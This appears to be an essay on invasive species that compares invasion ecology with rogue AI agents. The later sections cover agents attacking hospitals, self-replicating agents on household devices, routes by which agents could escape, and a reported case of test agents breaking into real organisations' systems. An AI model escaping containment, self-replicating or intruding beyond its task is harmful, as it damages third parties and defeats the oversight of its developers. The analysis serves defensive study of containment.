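Introduced plants have pushed many native plants past the first two thresholds. At a New Zealand site invaded by an introduced vine, for example, botanists could no longer find 24% of the native plant species after 26 years. The missing species included 37% of the herbs but none of the tall trees, which live much longer. The last thresholds are hard to confirm because some seeds can survive in the soil for over 400 years.

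Both explanations predict few plant extinctions so far, so the low count doesn't show which is right, but long-term records from the natives' refuges could. If there is an extinction debt, natives should keep losing populations after the invader has stopped spreading. If competition only confines them, their numbers should level off. *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora* predicts that a substantial debt will soon lead to extinctions on one of Chile's Robinson Crusoe Islands, but grazing animals also threaten the plants there. Competition probably confines most native plants to smaller areas without eliminating them, though some of those areas will be too small for the plants to survive.

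### Whether origin matters

In *Don't judge species on their origins*, Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists (Davis, Chew and colleagues, 2011) challenged the way conservationists treat introduced species, arguing that managers should judge a species by what it does rather than its origin. For example, the mountain pine beetle, then suspected of killing more trees in North America than any other insect, is native. They accepted that some introduced species are disastrous, and blamed avian malaria for the loss of more than half of Hawaii's native bird species. But they thought invaders weren't a major extinction threat to most species outside islands and lakes.

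Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi tested whether introduced species are more likely than native ones to cause extinctions. Experts had listed introduced species as a cause of 300 extinctions and native species as a cause of 28. Native species were never the only cause, and introduced species also contributed to 19 of those 28 extinctions. Experts may be quicker to blame introduced species, but that bias would have to be enormous to explain a tenfold difference. The difference in risk per species may be even larger, because native species outnumber introduced ones in most places.

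Still, most introduced species have no documented harmful effects. Roy and colleagues call a species invasive only if it does harm, and they count about 3,500 invasive species among more than 37,000 established introduced species. Nobody has studied many of the others closely. So although introduced species are more likely to cause extinctions, being introduced is a poor reason to assume that any particular species will.

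The critics also object that managers overlook the benefits of introduced species. Tamarisks are shrubs from Eurasia and Africa that people have blamed since the 1930s for using up water in the dry American West. Davis and colleagues cite later measurements showing that tamarisks use about as much water as comparable native plants, and an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, now prefers to nest in them. Yet between 2005 and 2009 Congress authorised $80 million to support tamarisk control and eradication. In 2022 Sax, Martin Schlaepfer and Julian Olden argued more generally that researchers should assess the benefits of introduced species as well as the harm.

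The harm done by an invader is often hard to separate from harm with other causes. Tamarisks survive under water management that kills native trees, so where they have replaced those trees, dams may be a bigger cause than the tamarisks. An invader's effects can also vary by place. An introduced comb jelly contributed to the collapse of anchovies in the Black Sea, but according to Roy and colleagues this hasn't happened in the Mediterranean, Baltic or North Sea.

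Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788, and researchers still disagree about why. Wallach and Lundgren concluded in 2025 that there was no compelling evidence that cats and foxes were primary causes. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* replies that several lines of evidence strongly implicate these predators in most of the extinctions, and that controlling them has benefited surviving mammals. That benefit is good evidence that the predators harm mammals now, but weaker evidence that they caused extinctions long ago.

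*Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* estimates that controlling the relevant invasive mammals could prevent 41–75% of the predicted losses of threatened vertebrate populations on islands. The benefit would be large on small, dry islands but may be slight on large, wet ones.

Simberloff (2011), in *Non-natives*, replied to Davis and colleagues on behalf of 141 signatories. He accused them of attacking positions that few ecologists hold, since nobody opposes all introduced species or tries to eradicate wheat. His more substantial objection was that harm can take decades to appear, as it did with the Brazilian pepper shrub in Florida, so calling a newcomer harmless can lead to bad decisions. In an accompanying letter, Manuel Lerdau and Jacob Wickham added that studying an invader's effects can take years, while control is often easiest soon after detection. They proposed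 setting priorities by a newcomer's reproduction, its dispersal, and how closely its potential food and enemies are related to those in its native range.

Davis and colleagues wrote that only four of 30 planned plant eradications in the Galápagos had succeeded, whereas Simberloff wrote that 27 invasive species were gone from the islands. These claims can both be true, because Simberloff's figure isn't limited to plants. An ecologist who declined to sign the reply wrote in *Why I was not one of the 141 scientists who objected* (Contemplative Mammoth, 2011) that Davis and colleagues were attacking the division of species into natives and invaders, not dismissing concern about particular species.

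The defenders' best argument is that harm can be delayed. Some species spread only after a long lag, and Soto found that invasions of European fresh waters often looked benign for about five years. But precaution can waste effort. For 20 years, park staff and hundreds of volunteers dug up devil's claw, a Mexican plant, along 60 kilometres of creek in northern Australia. The plant is still there, and Davis and colleagues found little evidence that it had ever done enough harm to justify the work.

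### What invasions cost

Roy and colleagues estimate that biological invasions cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, and call this a gross underestimate. Estimates like this rely on InvaCost, a public database of published costs. Diagne and colleagues (2021) used the entries they considered most reliable and put the average cost for 1970 to 2017 at $26.8 billion a year, and the cost in 2017 at about $163 billion. Two years of growth can't explain most of the gap between the 2017 and 2019 figures, so the estimates must depend heavily on which data and methods researchers use.

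Some of the reported growth in the cost of invasions probably comes from economists looking for costs more often, much as botanists' collecting habits can make a plant seem to spread. Roy and colleagues report that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970, which would make them about 900 times as high in 2019. The number of introduced species has grown far more slowly and, if past trends continue, will be only about a third higher in 2050 than in 2005, though existing invaders have also spread.

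Boltovskoy and colleagues (2022) objected that such totals include spending on control, even unnecessary control, and leave out benefits. Money spent removing tamarisks would count as a cost of tamarisks even if they did no harm. But control makes up only 8% of the IPBES total, and leaving out benefits matters more. The Nile perch, for example, supports a large export fishery, and a total of losses alone can't show whether people gained or lost money overall.

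Individual estimates can also depend on arbitrary prices. Pimentel and colleagues (2005) estimated that cats cost the United States $17 billion a year by multiplying 568 million dead birds by $30 each. Valuing each bird at $15 would cut the estimate by $8.5 billion, even though the number of birds killed would be the same.

The defenders point out that many countries and species have no cost estimates. The $423 billion figure could therefore understate total losses and still mislead anyone who takes it as the net effect. Roy and colleagues add that the benefits often go to a few people while many others bear the costs.

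### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how much water tamarisks use or whether plants in a refuge are still declining. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements.

Suppose two islands each have 100 plant species that grow nowhere else. People carry 50 species from each island to the other, and each island then loses five native species that nobody had carried. Each island now has 145 species instead of 100, but the world has 190 instead of 200, and the islands have become more alike. Whether this is an improvement depends on what people value. The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that some biologists define biodiversity or ecosystem health to exclude introduced species, which makes every introduction harmful by definition.

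People can also value the same animal differently. Introduced pigs help invasive plants spread through Hawaii's rainforest, but the pigs are important in local culture, and people hunt them for food and ceremonies. Even with a better estimate of the damage, people would still have to decide how much weight to give those traditions.

Russell and Blackburn (2017) accept informed scepticism but describe some opposition as science denialism, which they think arises when people confuse uncertainty about harm with differences in values. Crowley, Hinchliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Disagreement About Invasive Species Does Not Equate to Denialism*, reply that many of these conflicts concern ethics and culture as well as evidence. Precaution involves both the factual question of how likely a newcomer is to do serious harm and a value judgement about how much people should give up to avoid a small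 risk.

### Attack and competition by AI agents

The distinction between predators and competitors is useful for thinking about AI agents because the two kinds of harm require populations of very different sizes. A few agents can do serious damage if they break into computers, steal money or destroy data. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's networks without an established population outside the company. Agents that only competed with people, by renting computers, using electricity and selling services, would need to be very numerous to make much difference. Two million hijacked household devices would provide far too little computing power to affect its price, but Mirai flooded websites with traffic using fewer devices than that.

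Agents on hijacked computers would fall between the two categories, because they take resources directly from the owner. They are most like parasites. Agents that relied on a hospital's computers would lose their habitat by wrecking them. But agents that lived on cheap devices elsewhere could keep attacking the hospital until none of its computers worked, much as a predator with other prey can eat the last members of a rare species. Backups that aren't connected to any network would be the hospital's refuge.

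Competition might be harder to detect. If rogue agents took freelance work, some people's incomes would fall, but agents that companies run legally might be taking much more of the same work. Most native plants have survived competition from invaders, partly because their needs differ from the invaders'. AI agents might learn to do nearly any job on a computer, so people might not keep a share of that work. But people, unlike plants, can refuse to sell computing power to their competitors or buy services from them.

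The dispute over origin also applies to AI agents, since an agent that a company has authorised can do as much damage as a rogue one. To find out whether rogue agents are more dangerous, investigators could record whether the agents in each serious incident were authorised and what else contributed. They would also need to know how many agents of each kind were running, because authorised agents could cause most of the incidents simply because there are far more of them.

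## Early detection and eradication

Few invasive populations collapse on their own, so people usually have to intervene to get rid of one. Eradication means removing every individual from an area that the species is unlikely to recolonise. It's hard, but if it succeeds, nobody has to keep trapping, poisoning or weeding.

### Three conditions

Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the Tide*, list the standard requirements for eradicating a population. Besides planning and commitment, eradication requires that people remove individuals faster than the rest reproduce, that every individual be at risk of removal, and that none return.

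Suppose a population quadruples each generation when nobody interferes. If people remove a share h of it each generation before it breeds, the size of the next generation is

4(1 − h)N

A population that quadruples each generation shrinks only if more than 75% of it is removed each generation. At 90% removal, each generation is 40% as large as the last, so 10,000 individuals fall to 4,000, then 1,600, and reach an average of about one after ten generations. Some may still survive at that point. Five more generations at the same removal rate bring the average down to about 0.01, which leaves at most about a 1% chance that any survive. A third of the campaign therefore takes place when there is hardly anything left to find.

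The removal rate also has to stay above 75% when the animals are scarce and hard to find. If hunters kill 90% of a dense population but only 70% of a sparse one, the sparse population still grows by a fifth each generation, so the hunters will never eradicate it.

Nor does a very high kill rate help if some individuals are out of reach. Suppose poison kills every rat on an island except the 1% that live on a cliff where no bait lands. If there were 10,000 rats, the 100 survivors could replace all the losses within four generations. (Survivors may also be the individuals that best resist or avoid the poison, so a failed attempt can make the next one harder.)

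Nauru, a Pacific island country, eradicated three species of fruit fly between 1998 and 2000 with poisoned baits and lures, according to a chapter in Veitch and Clout's collection. The lure for the fourth species, the mango fly, works less well because some males mate before they respond to it. Even so, the share of traps that caught mango flies fell from 36% to 8% in the first months of 2000. Then local commitment faded, workers put out bait irregularly, and the flies multiplied again.

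### How often eradication succeeds

Success rates depend heavily on the target and on how researchers count unfinished campaigns. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to remove mammals, birds and a few other vertebrates from islands. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) covers 672 programmes, mostly against insects. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) examines 173 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases.

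| Source | Targets | Campaigns in the success rate | Success rate | Unfinished campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatz and colleagues | Vertebrates on islands | 1,227 | 88% | Left out |
| Tobin and colleagues | Insects and other arthropods | 505 | 78% | Left out |
| Pluess and colleagues | Invertebrates, plants, diseases | 173 | 51% | Counted as failures |

This difference in counting may explain much of the gap between the last two rows. If Tobin and colleagues had counted their 167 unfinished or unknown cases as failures, their rate would have been 59%.

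The 88% success rate that Spatz and colleagues report for island eradications also excludes 167 cases in which people cleared a species from an island and it later came back. If we count these cases as failures, the rate falls to 78%. Most of them involved rats, which reinvaded after about one in five successful eradications.

Selective reporting probably inflates all these rates, because agencies are less keen to publicise failures. If only half of the failed island campaigns are on record, the true success rate is still good, at about 79%, or 70% with reinvasions counted as failures.

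The size of a weed infestation greatly affects the chance of eradicating it. In Veitch and Clout's collection, Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations that Californian officials had tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

| Area over which the weed had spread | Eradicated | Still under treatment | Average hours of work per eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 63 |
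| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | None completed |

The officials had finished eradicating only 16 of the 22 infestations below one hectare, and only three of the seven between 0.1 and 1 hectare. EPPO, a plant-health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, is therefore too generous when it summarises these data as showing that eradication is almost always possible below about one hectare. The three successes above 100 hectares are also less impressive than they look, because the weeds were scattered and workers treated less than one hectare in each case. On the other hand, large infestations take longer to clear, so more of them would be unfinished at any given date even if all eventually succeeded.

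### Why islands do so well

Water keeps most land mammals from returning to an island after they are eradicated, and it gives the campaign a clear boundary. Aircraft can drop poison over the whole island, which puts every rat at risk at about the same time. Half of the islands cleared of rats cover no more than about 10 hectares, although by 2001 New Zealand was trying to clear one of about 11,000. Inhabited islands are harder, partly because poison can endanger pets and livestock, and the success rate on them is 82%.

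Success also depends on the kind of organism. Weeds, unlike rats, can survive for years as buried seed. Pluess and colleagues found that eradications of invertebrates, plants and diseases were no more likely to succeed on islands than elsewhere, and if anything slightly less likely. The 88% success rate therefore reflects vertebrates as well as islands, and we should not expect it for ants on an island or rats on a continent.

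### A mussel in Darwin and an ant in the American South

On 27 March 1999, divers surveying a marina in Darwin, Australia, found a Caribbean mussel at densities of up to 23,650 per square metre. They had found none there six months earlier. The mussel threatened a local pearl industry worth A$40 million.

Three days later the Northern Territory's cabinet held a special meeting, changed the regulations and approved the money. The next day officials quarantined three marinas. They listed 420 boats that might carry the mussel. By 7 April they had treated the first marina with chlorine and then copper sulphate, and the eradication succeeded.

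The eradication worked partly because it was fast and partly because each marina had double lock gates. The gates shut out the harbour's eight-metre tides, making each marina in effect a small island of water. Officials could poison everything inside, which they could hardly have done in the open harbour.

The American campaign against the red imported fire ant began in 1957, when the ant had already spread across much of the South. Aircraft scattered insecticides that killed wildlife and native ants that competed with the fire ant. The campaign lasted about two decades and cost roughly $200 million, and by the end the ant occupied far more land than at the start.

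### Early detection and rapid response

The Darwin officials had regular surveillance, legal authority to act and money available at once, all of which ecologists recommend for any rapid response. Without authority, early detection may achieve nothing. In Italy, animal-rights campaigners stopped officials from eradicating a small new population of grey squirrels. Veitch and Clout argue that control will now kill many more squirrels than eradication would have.

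Pluess and colleagues found that eradication campaigns were more likely to succeed if they started within about four years of the species' arrival or detection. For outbreaks larger than 4,905 hectares, 47% of campaigns that began within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15% of later ones. These cut-offs are approximate because software chose them to best fit the data. In the researchers' earlier analysis of 136 campaigns, only the extent of the infestation had a significant effect. Starting early probably helps mainly because the infestation is still small.

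Small infestations are also cheaper to remove. In the insect programmes, cost rose about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in area, from roughly $600,000 for one square kilometre to $10 million for a thousand. But somebody has to pay for surveillance every year, including years when there is nothing to find.

Suppose one new patch of a weed appears in a region each year. Surveying the region costs $20,000 and finds every patch. Removing a patch costs $2,000 after one year, and the cost doubles with each further year.

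| Years between surveys | Surveys, per year | Removal, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $4,667 | $11,333 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $12,500 |
| 8 | $2,500 | $63,750 | $66,250 |

Here a survey every three years is cheapest. Searching too often wastes some money, but searching too rarely can cost far more. If the removal cost quadrupled each year instead of doubling, it would be best to search every two years. The example also leaves out the damage the weeds do and the chance that a large patch can't be removed at all, and both are reasons to search more often. (So is the lag phase, since a plant that has stayed in one corner for decades may be about to leave it.)

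Californian officials declare a weed eradicated after three years without finding a plant, and for most insects the convention is two or three generations without a catch. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely each survey is to find any survivors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a few individuals survive. If each yearly survey has a 60% chance of finding them, three empty surveys reduce the chance that they are still there to 6%. If each survey has only a 20% chance, three empty surveys reduce it to 34%. Surveys of living plants also miss buried seeds. Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, therefore combines yearly search records with the infested area and the longest time that seeds can survive to estimate how long a programme must run.

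### The spongy moth

Caterpillars of the spongy moth, a European species, strip the leaves from oaks and many other trees. The moth escaped from an amateur naturalist's home near Boston in the late 1860s and now occupies much of north-eastern North America. People keep starting new colonies outside this area when they move vehicles or garden furniture with eggs on them. Tobin and colleagues counted 73 programmes against the moth, more than against any other species.

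Females of the European form of the spongy moth can't fly, so they attract males with a pheromone. Chemists identified it in 1970, and officials have since used traps baited with a synthetic version to find colonies while they are small. Eradication attempts in North America then increased sharply. Across all the insect programmes, the odds of success were about eight times as high for species that are easy to detect as for those that aren't.

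The moth also has a strong Allee effect, because many females in a sparse colony never attract a male. Officials therefore only need to shrink a colony below the size at which it tends to die out, rather than kill every moth. Using a model fitted to records of isolated colonies, Liebhold and Bascompte estimated in 2003 that killing just over 80% of the moths would usually eradicate a small colony.

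Officials can also raise the threshold without killing anything, by spreading so much synthetic pheromone that males can't find the females. Suppose a colony of N moths would quadruple each generation if every female mated, but only a share N/(N + m) of them do, where m measures how hard it is to find a mate. The next generation is then

4N × N/(N + m)

and the colony grows only if N is above m/3. If m is 30, the threshold is 10 moths, and a colony of 60 grows to 160 in one generation. If the pheromone raises m to 300, the threshold becomes 100. The same colony shrinks to 40, then 19, then 4, and is probably gone a generation later.

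This method works best on small, isolated colonies, so it can't clear the moth from the whole north-east. It also wouldn't work on an animal like the marbled crayfish, which reproduces without mating.

### Conficker

The Conficker worm began spreading in late 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. In January 2009 about a third of computers still lacked the fix. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them. The worm's creators needed to register only one address to send instructions, so defenders had to block them all.

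At first a small company, Support Intelligence, did much of the work of cutting the Conficker worm off from its creators. At its own expense, it registered 500 addresses a day that the worm could contact for updates. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a wider coalition took over in February 2009. It included Microsoft, security firms, the FBI and the registries that manage domains such as .com. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, dealt with contract rules that would have hindered the registries. The worm's creators responded with a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day across 110 domains. Some national registries refused to block addresses without a court order, and two mistakes in March let the creators update some of the infected machines. But the coalition mostly succeeded in keeping them from reaching the machines.

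Cutting infected machines off from Conficker's creators didn't clean them, and the worm could still spread. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked the infection in 62 countries using the blocked addresses, which defenders had redirected to their own servers. In a typical country, the number of infected machines rose until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the coalition formed, then fell by about 37% a year. After six years, nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected. At that rate, reducing a million infected machines to one would take about 30 years.

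Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. The Conficker worm declined no faster there than elsewhere. There were so few of these countries that the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, and internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Asghari and colleagues think ignoring it was a mistake, since a computer with an old infection is often open to new ones.

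### AI agents on scattered devices

If AI agents were copying themselves between household devices around the world, clean-up alone probably wouldn't outpace their growth. Conficker took about 18 months to fall by half once it was declining, whereas Zhou and Freeman estimate that self-replicating agents would double in days. Defenders would have to stop the growth some other way, perhaps by fixing the flaw that let the agents in or blocking the website they downloaded their weights from. Even a slow clean-up would then shrink the population, as long as the agents didn't find another way in.

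Reaching every instance would probably be harder still. Conficker was an easy target in several respects: its creators had abandoned it, removal tools were available, and infected machines regularly contacted servers that defenders controlled. Agents would not have to contact any such server. Like a buried seed, an agent on a device that was switched off, or a saved copy of its files, could survive the search. However, providers would have a stronger reason to act than they had with Conficker if the agents were attacking people.

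Agents that all ran on one company's hosted model would be more like mussels behind lock gates, since the company could reach every instance.

If agents need one another's help to break into computers, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, defenders might be able to use an Allee effect, in which groups below a critical size tend to shrink. Blocking communication between agents would then work like releasing pheromone to keep male moths from finding mates. In the example with a critical size of 463, a group of 1,000 agents would grow, but four isolated groups of 250 would each tend to shrink. Nobody has shown that real agents have such a threshold.

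Rogue AI agents could return after being eradicated, because people could release the same open-weight model again. Defenders might clear the agents from a company's network, much as people clear rats from an island, but they would have to keep checking for new arrivals.

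## Preventing introductions: pathways, inspection and ballast water

Eradication gets harder as a population grows, so keeping an invader out is usually cheaper than removing it. Banning species that have done harm elsewhere would miss many invaders, because they have no such record. Seebens and colleagues reported in 2018 that about a quarter of the introduced species that turned up in new countries between 2000 and 2005 had never been recorded as introduced anywhere before.

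Governments therefore also manage pathways, the routes that species travel by, such as ballast water, wooden pallets and the pet trade. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of pathway in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*. In the trade in live plants and animals, importers know which species they are bringing in, so officials can assess each one. Ships and pallets carry species by accident, and usually nobody has identified them. But nobody benefits from these species, so officials can try to keep all of them out without knowing what they are.

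Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, adds that the main pathway depends on the organism. People deliberately brought in 67% of the introduced plants that now grow wild in Australia. In the United States, the number of introduced insects, molluscs and plant diseases correlates strongly with trade volume, which suggests that most came by accident.

### Ballast water

A ship without a full cargo takes on ballast water to stay stable. When it loads cargo, it pumps out the water and anything living in it. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, attribute 65% of invasions in the Great Lakes and St Lawrence basin since 1959 to ballast water from ocean-going ships.

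Replacing ballast water in mid-ocean should prevent many invasions of a freshwater basin, because it flushes out most of the organisms and the salt kills many of the rest. The Great Lakes had voluntary guidelines for this exchange from 1989 and a legal requirement from 1993. Yet Holeck, Mills and colleagues (2004) found in *Bridging Troubled Waters* that the apparent invasion rate then rose. The 1993 rule applied only to ships that declared ballast. Ships fully loaded with cargo were exempt, although their "empty" ballast tanks still held some water and mud. When these ships unloaded at one port, they took on lake water, which mixed with the residue, and they released the mixture at the next port.

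Canada closed this gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008 by requiring all ocean-going ships to flush their ballast tanks with seawater, and inspectors board every ship to check. In an article for The Conversation, Ricciardi reports that biologists detected 19 new invaders from 1981 to 1993, 26 from 1994 to 2006, and four from 2007 to 2019.

The last drop, of 85%, is too large to be luck. If the true rate had been the same in the last two periods, the chance of so few of the 30 species turning up in the later one would be less than one in 30,000. The dates are inexact because a species may live in a lake for years before anyone finds it. Some of the 26 may have arrived before 1993, so the first rule may have worked better than it seemed.

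The drop is also larger than ballast water's 65% share of past invasions, so even a rule that stopped every ballast invasion might not explain all of it. Ballast may have accounted for a larger share of invasions by the 1990s, or other pathways may have declined too. McGill University acknowledges that other factors could have contributed but calls ballast regulation the overwhelming primary cause, which seems right given the size and timing of the drop.

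An international convention on ballast water came into force in September 2017. At first it let ships exchange their ballast water at sea, but since September 2024 nearly all the ships it covers have had to meet a limit on living organisms, usually by filtering the water and treating it with ultraviolet light or chlorine. Treatment should help most between saltwater ports, where ocean water doesn't kill the organisms in the tanks. The limit for larger organisms (at least 0.05 millimetres across) is fewer than ten per cubic metre, so a ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres could still legally release almost 100,000. The convention therefore reduces propagule pressure but doesn't eliminate it. The Great Lakes figures are evidence that flushing works, but they don't show how well treatment works at sea.

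### Wood packaging

Beetles and other wood-boring insects travel inside pallets and crates. An international standard, ISPM 15, requires exporters to heat the wood to 56°C throughout for at least 30 minutes, or to fumigate it, and then stamp it. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) found that the infestation rate of wood packaging entering the United States fell by as much as 52% after the standard took effect there. Measured against New Zealand's records from the early 1990s, the reduction was closer to 97%. Infestation was more common then, and the larger figure includes every improvement since, even those the standard didn't cause.

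Some insects still get through. In a 2006 survey at six American ports, 9.4% of 5,945 stamped items had bark, and 1.2% of those with bark had live insects of concern underneath, or about 0.1% of all the stamped items. The survey couldn't show whether these insects had survived treatment or moved in afterwards. Since 2009 the standard has also required exporters to remove the bark, and Haack (2022) found that wood with bark became significantly less common. Some wood borers also survive heat treatment, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers*.

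Inspection couldn't replace treatment, because American inspectors examine 2% of cargo or less and insects inside wood often leave no visible sign. Suppose 1,000 infested crates arrive, and inspectors open 2% of all crates at random and notice half the infestations. They would stop ten infested crates, whereas a treatment that halves infestation would rid 500 of them of insects. Real inspectors do better because they concentrate on risky cargo, such as stone and machinery. Insp 
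ections also give exporters a reason to treat the wood properly.

### Screening plants before import

Australia used to rely on a list of prohibited plants, most of them known weeds or carriers of pests. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, a 1996 review found the list inadequate, and the next year the country began screening new plants before import. Assessors score each plant by answering up to 49 questions about its history, biology and ecology. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* reports that they accept plants that score below one, reject those above six and study the rest further.

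Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009) reviewed the decisions of Australia's weed risk screen in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* and concluded that it can catch plants that have never been weeds anywhere. Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) averaged tests of the screen from several countries and islands in *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* and found that it correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of plants that hadn't become invasive.

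The 30% error rate for harmless plants is a serious problem because most plants are harmless. This base-rate problem also affects medical tests for rare diseases. Suppose importers propose 1,000 new plants. The table's middle row uses Australian totals from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the other rows use Australian totals from the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the Weed Risk Assessment system*. The table assumes the same accuracy in every row.

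| What counts as a weed | Share of introduced plants | Weeds rejected | Harmless plants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plant established in the wild | 11.4% | 102 | 266 |
| Plants that became invasive and did economic harm | 5.4% | 49 | 284 |
| Plants legally declared noxious | 1.7% | 16 | 295 |

In the middle row, the screen lets in only five of the 54 invaders, but 85% of the plants it rejects are harmless. In the bottom row, it rejects 19 harmless plants for every weed.

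Whether the screen is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Invasive garden plants do about $2 billion of damage a year in Australia, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* (O'Donnell, 2006) reports that imported plants account for about $2.5 billion of the ornamental plant industry. If Australia had always used the screen, it might have avoided nine-tenths of that damage and given up three-tenths of that trade, or $750 million. The actual loss would be smaller, because people who couldn't buy one plant would often buy another. Even with a $750 million loss, the screen would break even if it prevented only 38% of the damage.

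The real savings are much smaller because most of today's weeds arrived before 1997. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff, whose study produced these figures, estimated that screening costs about $213,000 a year, pays for itself in just over ten years and saves up to $1.8 billion over 50 years.

Lonsdale doubts that the screen is as accurate as the tests suggest. Testers often score known weeds using information about how they grow abroad, whereas a real assessor would have to judge them from how they grow in their native range. Some plants counted as harmless may also still be in a lag phase. A critical review, *Weed risk assessment*, goes further and concludes that such systems are usually too inaccurate for the low base rates involved, even after allowing for the costs of each mistake. Lodge and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because the damage from one invader far exceeds the benefits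 of one harmless plant. For Australian garden plants, screening seems worthwhile even if the tests overstate its accuracy by a fair amount, but it might not be for a group of species that rarely does harm.

### When prevention beats control

In *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (2002), Leung, Lodge and colleagues calculated how much it is worth spending to keep zebra mussels out of a lake with a power plant. Nobody can clear the mussels from a whole lake, so after an invasion the plant has to keep poisoning the ones that clog its pipes. Each treatment costs $1.6 million, and the model's best schedule was one a year.

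To estimate the risk, they used 95 lakes in Michigan, of which 56% were still free of mussels after seven years. If the risk is constant, the chance of invasion per month is

p = −ln(0.56)/84 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%. Prevention is then worthwhile if

C < E(W₀ − W₁)

where C is its monthly cost, E is how much it reduces the monthly chance of invasion, and W₀ and W₁ are the total future benefits, minus costs, of an uninvaded and a newly invaded lake under the best management.

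Cutting the monthly risk of invasion by a tenth, from 0.7% to 0.63%, was worth up to $27,000 a month, which implies that an invasion would cost about $39 million in total. If an invasion would cost only $390,000, the same reduction would be worth about $270 a month, too little to pay an inspector. Prevention therefore makes most sense where an invasion would be very costly and control would have to continue indefinitely.

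The model counts only damage to the power plant, and Leung and colleagues had no measurements of what real prevention achieves. They thought a staffed inspection station would cost less than $324,000 a year, but they could only guess whether it would cut the risk by a tenth. The best choice also depends on the planning period. In a separate, invented example, prevention was a good investment over 25 years, but spending nothing was best over five. Politicians who face an election in five years may therefore prefer to spend nothing.

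Governments spend far more on managing invasions than on preventing them. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) reports $2.8 billion of recorded spending on prevention between 1960 and 2020, compared with $72.7 billion on managing species that had already arrived and $1,131 billion of damage. On average, spending on a species began about 11 years after the first recorded damage.

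These totals don't prove that prevention is underfunded. Spending could be low because prevention is cheap. Also, only 24 countries reported prevention costs separately, and some of the others may have included them in ordinary customs budgets. But the 11-year delay is hard to defend, especially since small infestations are much cheaper to remove.

### How AI agents could get out

The pathways for AI agents also differ in whether anybody intends the release and what could stop it.

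| Pathway | Nearest ecological parallel | Safeguard before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of secret weights | Smuggling | Restrict access and limit how much data can leave | One successful theft is enough |
| Open-weight release | Sale of live plants | Test the model, and leave dangerous material out of its training | Users can retrain the model |
| Tests left connected to the internet | An open door in a quarantine laboratory | Disconnect the test and check the connection independently | Mistakes between developer and contractor |
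| Deliberate launch | Releasing rabbits to hunt | Monitor customers' accounts | An open-weight model needs no account |

Anthropic disclosed a case of the third kind in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that three models had got into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left the tests connected to the internet.

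One model, Opus 4.7, couldn't reach its fictional target and broke into a real website with the same name. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the account it had reached as unrelated to the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

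These models were trying to complete the test, and Axios describes no attempt to copy themselves. The case still shows that an agent can get out without planning to escape. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but developers run enough tests for incidents to occur anyway. Since nobody needs these tests to reach strangers' computers, developers could apply the same precaution to every test, as port officials do with pallets, without first deciding which models are dangerous. Anthropic similarly halted all cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its systems.

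Open-weight release is harder to regulate because people want the models. Researchers can examine and modify them, companies can run them without sending private data to a supplier, and defenders can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Many of the self-replication experiments also depended on open-weight models. But a developer that discovers a danger after release can't recall the copies, so any safeguard has to be in place beforehand.

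Developers could leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training, but this safeguard might not be enough. If it lowered a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, the model would still be a much better hacker than a previous model that had scored 30%. If an agent's chance of copying itself fell in the same proportion as the score, R would fall by only a ninth, enough to stop a population only if R had been below 1.125. Anyone with the weights could also try to restore the missing skills with further training.

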